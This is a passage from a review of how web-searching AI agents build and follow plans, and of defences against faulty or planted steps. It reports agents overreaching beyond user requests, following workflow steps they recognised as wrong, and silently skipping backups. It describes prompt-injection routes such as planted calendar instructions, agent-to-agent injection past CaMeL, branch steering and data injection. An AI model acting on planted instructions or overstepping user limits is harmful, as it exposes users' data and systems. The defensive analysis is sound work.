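In ten of the 12 combinations, models did worse when bad steps followed the good ones than when the workflow stopped after the good ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that models keep relying on a workflow that has been useful so far. The results support this only weakly, because bad steps may do roughly the same damage whatever comes before them. In the tool tasks, adding bad steps after good ones lowered scores by 7 to 13 points, while an entirely bad workflow lowered them by 2 to 12 points compared with no workflow.

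A model can notice an error in a workflow and still follow it. One problem asked how many rearrangements of six numbers have an order (the fewest repetitions that return every number to its starting place) that divides 6. Halfway through, the workflow changed "divides 6" to "equals 6". In one run, a small Qwen model recognised the inconsistency but followed the workflow anyway. The model solved the problem in one of 16 attempts.

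Larger models were not reliably better at resisting bad workflows. On 500 WebShop shopping tasks, these workflows lowered the scores of Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters by 5.6, 9.8 and 11.4 points respectively.

The researchers then trained the 9-billion-parameter model on successful actions paired with bad workflows. This cut the damage from bad workflows from 9.8 points to 0.6, but it also cut the benefit of good ones from 10.4 points to 2.8. The model had mostly learned to give workflows less weight, which would be a poor tradeoff for an agent that searches the web because it needs a procedure.

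### Putting the correction in front of the agent

An agent that has made a mistake might still find the right page in a later search. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested this with two openly available models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, which searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They picked questions that each model had answered wrongly from memory. In half the runs, they put the wrong answer into the conversation as the model's earlier guess.

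They then helped the agent by either placing a page with the right answer first in the initial search results or giving the agent the decisive passage before it started. Search results showed only a title and a short preview, so the agent had to open a page to read it. The ranges in the table cover runs with and without the earlier wrong answer.

| Measure | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a decisive page without help | 24–32% | 8–19% |
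| Opened a decisive page when the right page came first | 36–40% | 38–46% |
| Gain in accuracy from placing the page first | 22.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Gain in accuracy from handing over the passage | 57.1 points | 26.0 points |

When the right page was at the top of the list, both agents left it unopened in more than half of the runs. Giving them the passage worked much better. Nemotron's smaller gain from ranking could be due to chance, since the tests used only about 25 questions per model.

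Nemotron often failed to stop searching. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the decisive passage from the start but kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds, and gave no answer. When it did answer in the required form, it was right in 21 of 26 cases, so it could use the passage.

A separate test without search tools measured how much an earlier answer influences a model. Four models received passages that contained the right answer, sometimes after a confident statement of their own wrong answer. That statement lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 points but lowered the other three models' accuracy by two points at most. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and gpt-oss-120b lost 12.6, though gpt-oss-120b declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

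These were factual puzzles, and no agent revised a task list. Still, a planner that checks its own list is in a similar position, because its input already contains the faulty step it wrote. Ranking the official PostgreSQL documentation first may not be enough to get the agent to correct that step. The agent should be more likely to correct it if the scaffold puts the relevant passage next to the step.

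### People who review the plan

A user may know things about the task that the agent doesn't, such as which files matter. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether users' involvement improves the result. In a simulation, 248 participants each worked through six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and paying a credit card bill, with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant's plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

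The researchers divided the participants into four groups. The first could edit the plan before it ran, the second could correct each action during execution, the third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. The table shows how often the task ended correctly.

| Task and initial plan | Neither | Edited the plan | Supervised the actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
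| Card payment (flawed) | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair (flawed) | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms (correct) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights (correct) | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip (correct) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing helped with the currency plan, which had put two transactions into one step, so the assistant carried out only one of them. Most people still did not fix the fault. Editing made all three correct plans worse on average, and significantly fewer people got their alarms set properly. The differences between the overall averages were not statistically significant.

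Supervising the actions helped most with the trip. The plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The plan contained only a step to choose an itinerary, so a person couldn't see the mistake until there was an actual itinerary to compare with the request.

Participants were poor at telling which plans to trust. Of those who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones. Letting people edit did not significantly improve the accuracy of their trust on any of the six tasks, and it reduced accuracy on the alarm task. The plans misled people, He and colleagues suggest, because they were well organised and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

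This probably overstates the misplaced trust, because the researchers counted anyone who trusted a flawed plan as mistaken, even though the flawed card-payment plan led to the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs. The fault in the currency plan also broke a formatting rule that was specific to this assistant and that participants had only just learned in a tutorial.

The study's model is now very old, and participants risked none of their own money. They earned a bonus of only £0.05 for each good plan and each correct result. People may read more carefully when an agent is about to pay from their own account. But reviewing was the participants' whole job, and it still increased their mental effort and lowered their confidence. A user who delegates a task to save time has less reason to read every step than they did.

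### Approving one action at a time

A user can approve individual actions instead of reviewing the whole plan. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, and a second had a model review them. The third set rules in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

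The people with standing rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, 20.1 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. People in this group had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran.

At four rules per person, the group must have had 35 people, who faced 245 unwanted actions in total. About 60% of those actions therefore ran. The difference between the groups implies that people who had to approve every action still let through about 40% of the unwanted ones. These actions came from the agent's own overreach, so the study doesn't measure how people respond to a step that an attacker has designed to look routine.

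It is unclear why the standing rules did worse. They cut the number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, which should have left more attention for each one. People may have felt they had already dealt with the risk when they set the rules. Yan compared the three arrangements as wholes, so the results can't distinguish between such explanations.

Many people stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't tell the user enough. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any commands. The study started from reports, so it can't show what share of all users approve actions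 without reading them.

Experienced users also vary in how closely they watch agents. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners' attention depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. This is reasonable if the danger is visible, but when an agent skips a backup, the user sees no approval request because there is no action to approve.

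### When a bad plan becomes a habit

Agents can save a plan after a task and reuse it. These saved plans are often called skills or workflows. *Memp* (2025) reports that saved procedures help agents succeed more often and take fewer steps on similar tasks. One careful review of a saved plan can also cover every later use.

The benefit seems to depend on who checks the procedure. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites a benchmark in which skills that people had curated raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered success rates by 1.3 points. That drop is small, but it suggests that agents don't reliably pick out what is worth keeping from their own work.

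Silent errors are especially likely to survive this selection. If a plan stops with an error message, the agent may never add it to the library, or may repair it first, as UI-Evol does with web instructions. A plan that skips the backup finishes normally, so the agent may record it as a success. If the agent then uses that plan every week for a year, the user has no backup of that year's work.

A saved plan is also harder to doubt than a web page. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, warns that a stored procedure loses the evidence that justified it. For example, the agent may be unable to tell that a step worked only because of an unusual setting on one machine. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that a model can weigh a remembered fact against other evidence but can run a remembered skill directly, so a mistake in the skill has immediate consequences.

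Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how much a false memory can mislead a model. They gave a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model a short note that supposedly summarised its records, and a tool for searching those records. The model answered 95.6% of the questions correctly with an accurate note, 21.1% with no note, and 10.0% with a note containing one false detail. It searched the records in 65.6% of the runs with a false note, slightly less often than with an accurate one. All the correct answers with a false note came from runs in which the model searched, but most runs with a search still ended in a wrong answer. The test had only 30 questions, and its notes contained facts, so the results may differ for saved plans.

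Even a sound plan can fail when the next task is slightly different. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) tested saved skills on 382 workplace tasks across six professional roles. Some skills had become so specific to one role that they worked less well in another. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) describes agents that retrieve a written workflow, have trouble fitting it to the task, and leave out intermediate steps. A PostgreSQL plan that worked on a server with matching checksum settings could stop with an error on a server where the settings don't match. If the agent leaves out the backup step, the reused plan will still appear to work.

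## Designs that limit what web text can do to a plan

Neither models nor people reliably catch bad steps, so some developers build scaffolds that block certain steps even if nobody notices them. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to meet this standard with current models, so they propose agents that can do less.

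Unlike the reminder prompts and filters tested in SafeSearch, these designs don't need a model to recognise a planted instruction. That is an advantage because published injection defences have often weakened under attacks adapted to them, as Ma, Li and colleagues found in *AutoDojo* (2026).

### Planning before reading

In a pipeline like Agent S, the plan *P* depends on the user's task *T* and the web knowledge *W*. Leaving out the screen and the agent's memory, this is:

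*P* = LLM(*T*, *W*)

The *plan-then-execute* pattern removes *W*:

*P* = LLM(*T*)

The agent still reads outside text while it carries out the plan, but that text can't add a step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. Before opening the calendar, the assistant writes a plan to read today's entries and email the result to John's address. If an entry contains a planted instruction to send files to a stranger, the assistant doesn't send them, because the plan has no such step.

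*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide for developers, adds that the plan must not change during execution, and that a program can check it against fixed rules before the first step runs. The stored copy also needs protection, because when Patlan and colleagues added steps to Agent-E's stored plan, those steps got past defences that stopped most web injections.

Plan-then-execute controls which actions the agent takes but not the data those actions use, so text from the planted calendar entry can still go into the email and change what it says.

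### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on an idea that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two models. The privileged model can use tools but never reads outside text, and the quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how CaMeL turns this into a working system:

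1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a Python program that does the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the results of each tool call in variables that the privileged model never sees.
3. If the program has to make sense of outside text, it calls the quarantined model and stores the answer in another variable.
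4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks these records against security policies. For example, a policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone without permission to read it.

This gives *control-flow integrity*, which means that every tool call follows a program based only on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add one. The model that chooses the actions never reads planted instructions, however persuasive they are.

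False data can still get past CaMeL's normal policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that corrupt an agent's data without changing its intended actions, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's two models but no policies, and 23.1% with normal policies. A strict setting, which also tracks the indirect influence of outside data on the program, lowered the rate to zero. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems. In a planning pipeline, an outdated command or a false claim about a tool is also bad data, so it could get past normal policies too.

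### What the isolation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks in which one agent delegates professional work to four others. Running CaMeL in every agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The privileged model has to write code to process a tool's output without seeing any of that output, so the researchers first had to add a description of each tool's output format.

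They also ran 949 attack cases per model on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. CaMeL lowered the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but the benefit depended heavily on the model. Without CaMeL, the rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1, 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. CaMeL therefore had a drawback and no measurable benefit for GPT-5.5 in this test, though the researchers caution that stronger attacks might still succeed against that model.

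All the attacks that got past CaMeL worked because one agent's output became another agent's instructions. In a separate demonstration, three agents were all running CaMeL. One retrieved job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent put a summary of the results into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the details to an outsider.

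Pipelines that divide searching and planning between agents could easily have this weakness, because the planner treats web text as trusted if the search agent's summary arrives as part of its instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues address this with multi-CaMeL, which makes agents send instructions and outside data separately and uses the interpreter to enforce the separation. No attack succeeded against it. On the professional tasks, it lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

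Computer use is harder because a planner that can't see the screen has to prepare for everything that might appear on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to OSWorld by having the planner write a program with many alternative branches. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo tasks. About half of each plan consisted of alternatives that never ran.

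With this design, frontier models kept at most 57% of their usual performance. An attacker could also steer the agent down a branch already in the plan. For example, if the plan includes closing any cookie notice, the agent might click on an advertisement that imitates one.

### When the agent doesn't know the steps

All these designs require the planner to write the plan from the user's request. But an agent searches for how to upgrade PostgreSQL because it doesn't know the steps or isn't sure of them. The plan then has to come from the untrusted text that CaMeL keeps away from the planner. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge this as a fundamental limitation of designs with a privileged and a quarantined model.

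The planner could write the procedure from memory, but that gives up the benefit of searching and risks critical mistakes like those in Chang and colleagues' tests.

The planner could also write a program that searches the web, has the quarantined model extract the commands, and runs them. This program would have control-flow integrity, since its sequence of calls (search, extract, run) never changes. But the commands would still come from the web page, so the guarantee would protect the user from very little. A policy could forbid running any command that came from the web, but then the agent couldn't follow the official documentation either.

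*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes a smaller version of the problem. If an online service changes its address, an agent with a fixed plan may keep repeating the failed call. To finish the task, it has to read the updated documentation and change its plan. Debugging is similarly difficult, because each failed test can change what the agent should do next.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on 60 shopping, GitHub and everyday-errand tasks that can't be planned fully in advance. Each task required the agent to follow a helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. By the researchers' count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning, so good results on AgentDojo are weak evidence that a defence works for agents that learn steps as they go.

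The table shows results for four defences that restrict an agent's actions. Tool Filter chooses the permitted tools at the start. Progent sets rules for using tools and can update them during the task. DRIFT writes a plan and constraints at the start, then has a model judge any departures from them.

| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | ASR, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
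| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 0.8% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Its attack success rate was also zero, but that result means less because the agent completed no tasks. DRIFT preserved the most utility, probably because it can approve changes to its plan. Some of AgentDyn's researchers, including Li, also created DRIFT.

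These designs would probably hinder agents less in ordinary use than the results suggest, because every task was chosen to need replanning. The researchers also told agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which a real agent could do when its plan no longer works. The models in the table are fairly old, and newer ones might write better plans and rules, but even a stronger model can't plan a step it has no information about.

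Agents also seem to be most vulnerable when users let outside text decide which actions to take. Ma and colleagues grouped AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user specified. In the most open tasks, such as doing everything on an online to-do list, the user didn't name any action. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the attack success rate was 87.5% for these tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds. Asking an agent to find out how to do something and then do it is also fairly open, because the user chooses the goal but the steps come from the web.

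Progent, DRIFT and a defence called ROPE kept the attack success rate at 11% or less for all three kinds of task. Progent and DRIFT achieved this partly by often giving the agent read-only permission on the most open tasks. This protects the user but also prevents the agent from doing work that requires changes, such as upgrading a database.

### Fixing the limits and leaving the steps open

A compromise is to fix what the agent may do before it searches, but let web text suggest steps within those limits:

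*L* = Limits(*T*)

*P* = LLM(*T*, *W*)

The scaffold runs a step from *P* only if *L* permits it. *L* specifies which tools the agent may use, which data it may read or change, and who may receive that data. The user, the developer or a model can write *L*, as long as no web text influences it.

This approach is promising because someone can often write the limits without knowing the procedure. A user who asks an agent to set up backups in an accounting program may not know which menu to use, but does know which files to copy, where the copies should go, and that nobody else should receive them.

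For the constructed PostgreSQL example, the limits might be:

- The agent may install software only from the server's existing package sources.
- It may create files but not delete any databases or old data.
- It may connect only to those package sources and to websites it needs to read.

The first limit would block the planted upgrade assistant, and the second would stop the agent from deleting the old data too early. Both work even if nobody recognises that the advice is bad. The limits would not catch the wrong checksum setting, the outdated script or the invented option, because all three are mistakes in steps the agent is allowed to take.

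These limits might also stop the upgrade. If the existing package sources don't include PostgreSQL 18, the agent needs to add the PostgreSQL project's own source, which the first limit forbids. Somebody would have to relax the rule, quite possibly because of instructions on a web page. *APEX* (2026) makes the general point that rules written in advance can't cover every open-ended task, and that stricter rules also block work the user wanted.

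How much Progent lowers task completion depends greatly on the tasks. Ma and colleagues found that it lowered normal task completion on AgentDojo by at most 7 points. In Li and colleagues' tests, where agents had more tools and had to change their plans, it lowered GPT-4o's completion rate from 53.3% to 6.7%. Many of Progent's mistakes came from assigning the wrong permissions, and over a long task these mistakes could block nearly every useful tool.

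Limits on individual actions can also allow harm, because authorised actions can be harmful together even when none is harmful alone (*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*). For example, an agent might have permission to read client records and to email a supplier, but the user wouldn't want it to send the supplier those records. Rules therefore have to cover where data goes as well as which tools the agent uses, as CaMeL's policies do.

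The agent may also need a particular value from the web, such as the name of a package. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) proposes letting such values through after an independent check. In its example, a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. A component that hasn't seen the name uses trusted sources to work out what would be acceptable, for example a list of suitable packages. An ordinary program then compares the name with that list and passes it to the planner only if it matches. An attacker can make the check fail but can't get an arbitrary name approved.

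In tests based on RedTeamCUA, a benchmark of attacks on computer-use agents, Seip and colleagues' system completed 86.2% of tasks with the model Qwen3.8-27B. Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL completed 18.5% with the same model. No attack succeeded against Seip and colleagues' system.

The system's task is easier than that of an agent on the open web, though. The user lists trusted websites and contacts in advance, the agent works only on those sites, and the threat model excludes hacked sites. The check is also designed for short values, such as names and addresses. It can't approve a page of free text, so an agent couldn't use it to accept a whole unfamiliar procedure.

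### PlanGuard's second plan

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, leave the agent free to read outside text but compare its actions with a separate plan. An isolated planner sees only the user's instruction and the list of tools. It writes a reference set of expected actions, each with a tool and its parameters, such as a date or a file name. PlanGuard then stops each action before it runs and does the following:

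1. If the action exactly matches one in the reference set, PlanGuard allows it.
2. If the tool isn't in the reference set, PlanGuard blocks the action.
3. If the tool is in the set but the parameters differ, another model decides whether the action still fits the user's intent.

Gong and Deng tested this on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attack cases, using DeepSeek-V3.2. PlanGuard lowered the ASR from 72.8% to zero and wrongly blocked 1.49% of harmless actions. Without the model in the third step, it would have blocked 27% of harmless actions in one part of the benchmark and 38% in the other, often because of small differences like the one between "last_week" and "lastweek".

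The 72.8% doesn't describe a normal agent, because the researchers had told the agent to obey any command in a tool's output so that they could measure PlanGuard separately from the model's own resistance. The benchmark also suits PlanGuard. It has 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' goals, so checking the tool's name alone may stop most attacks. According to Li and colleagues, its tasks average one step and two tools. The low rate of false alarms therefore doesn't show how PlanGuard would treat a longer procedure that the agent had to look up.

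Suppose the official PostgreSQL documentation tells the agent to stop both servers, which requires a tool for controlling services. If the isolated planner didn't expect that step, PlanGuard would block it immediately, even though it is correct, just as it would block a planted step. PlanGuard's third step, which allows for differences, applies only when the reference set already includes the tool.

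Many desktop and coding agents instead have one general tool that can run any command. Its name would nearly always be in the reference set, so the model in the third step would have to judge every unexpected command. The model would probably allow the agent to stop the servers, but it might also allow the planted upgrade assistant, which seems to fit the user's request. The model also reads the agent's stated reasons for each action, which the agent writes after reading the web, so a persuasive page could influence the decision indirectly.

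Gong and Deng argue that even an attacker who knew how PlanGuard works would find it hard to deceive, but they didn't test this. They acknowledge a related problem with requests such as "pay the bill in the email". The isolated planner can predict a payment, but it can't check the amount or recipient because it has no access to the bill.

### Checking individual steps

Agents that plan from the web will still need checks on individual steps, because permission limits don't show whether a permitted step is correct.

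The scaffold can require **a recorded source** for every step, which would flag the invented option in the PostgreSQL plan. But models also attach real links to invented steps, so the record would be more useful if it included the original passage. A program could then check whether the exact command appears in the passage, which would catch an invented option even if the link worked. This check wouldn't catch a bad step copied accurately from a bad page, although provenance tagging can help when several steps depend on a single website.

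Comparing each step with the software maker's official documentation could catch outdated commands and restore missing conditions. In the PostgreSQL example, it would show that the script no longer exists and that the user should check the new server before deleting the old data. The scaffold should get the documentation's address from a trusted list, because Zscaler found a scam page that imitated a package's documentation. Yoon and colleagues' planner wrote some faulty plans even with the official manual, so the comparison can also go wrong.

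A program can look up a package in its registry before installing it and reject names that don't exist. Churilov found invented package names in 2.2% to 3.4% of models' answers, so this check would catch some errors. But a lookup confirms only that somebody has registered the name, so it gives no protection once an attacker has uploaded harmful code under it. Stricter checks can also reject good packages. In *Names Can Hurt*, about half of the names that an automatic checker flagged did exist, although some of those may have been risky.

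**Dry runs.** Some programs can test an operation without carrying it out. The check mode of pg_upgrade would reveal the wrong checksum setting before anything changed. It wouldn't flag the later deletion of the old data, because it doesn't test that step. The agent also has to use a check that exists, and in the constructed plan the option that was supposed to verify the data was invented.

**Sandboxes.** A sandbox is a closed environment where a program can't affect the real system. An agent could try the upgrade there on a copy of the database to find steps that fail and check whether the new server works. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend sandboxes as good practice for all agents where possible, but they don't measure their effect. A trial might not expose the planted assistant, because software with a hidden back door can otherwise work normally, and the agent would then install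 it on the real server.

**Backups.** A backup can restore lost data, but it can't reverse a payment or the theft of a password. The scaffold should make the backup automatically, since the plan may leave it out, and keep it where the agent can't delete it, since the plan may include a step to free disk space. Restoring the data doesn't fix the plan, so the agent may repeat the faulty step.

**Approval.** The scaffold can ask the user before payments, deletions, messages and other actions that are hard to reverse. Asking only about these would give the user fewer requests to read, but people can still approve things they don't want, as Yan's study showed. A request to delete the old PostgreSQL data would be more useful if it showed the documentation's condition and whether the agent had tested the new server.

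The table compares the five faults with these measures. Its entries are based mainly on how each measure works, because the tests of CaMeL and PlanGuard used attacks and didn't cover honest mistakes in web instructions.

| Fault | Planning before reading | Limits set in advance | Most useful checks on a step | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad source | Web text can't add steps, but it can supply wrong data | Reduce the damage | Official documentation, dry run | Wrong advice that runs without an error |
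| Distorted summary | A summary can't add steps, but it can supply wrong data | Reduce the damage, for example by forbidding deletion | Original passage beside the step, official documentation, backup | A missing condition that no one compares with the source |
| Missing or unsuitable step | No help, and the planner has less information | Block some unsuitable steps but can't supply missing ones | Official documentation, dry run, trial in a sandbox | A skipped precaution that causes no error |
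| Invented step | No help, and the planner relies more on memory | Reduce the damage | Exact match with the source passage, registry lookup | An invented package name that an attacker has registered |
| Planted step | Blocks new actions, but not false data | Block steps outside the limits; PlanGuard also blocks unexpected tools | Official documentation, sandbox, approval | A harmful step that fits both the task and the limits |
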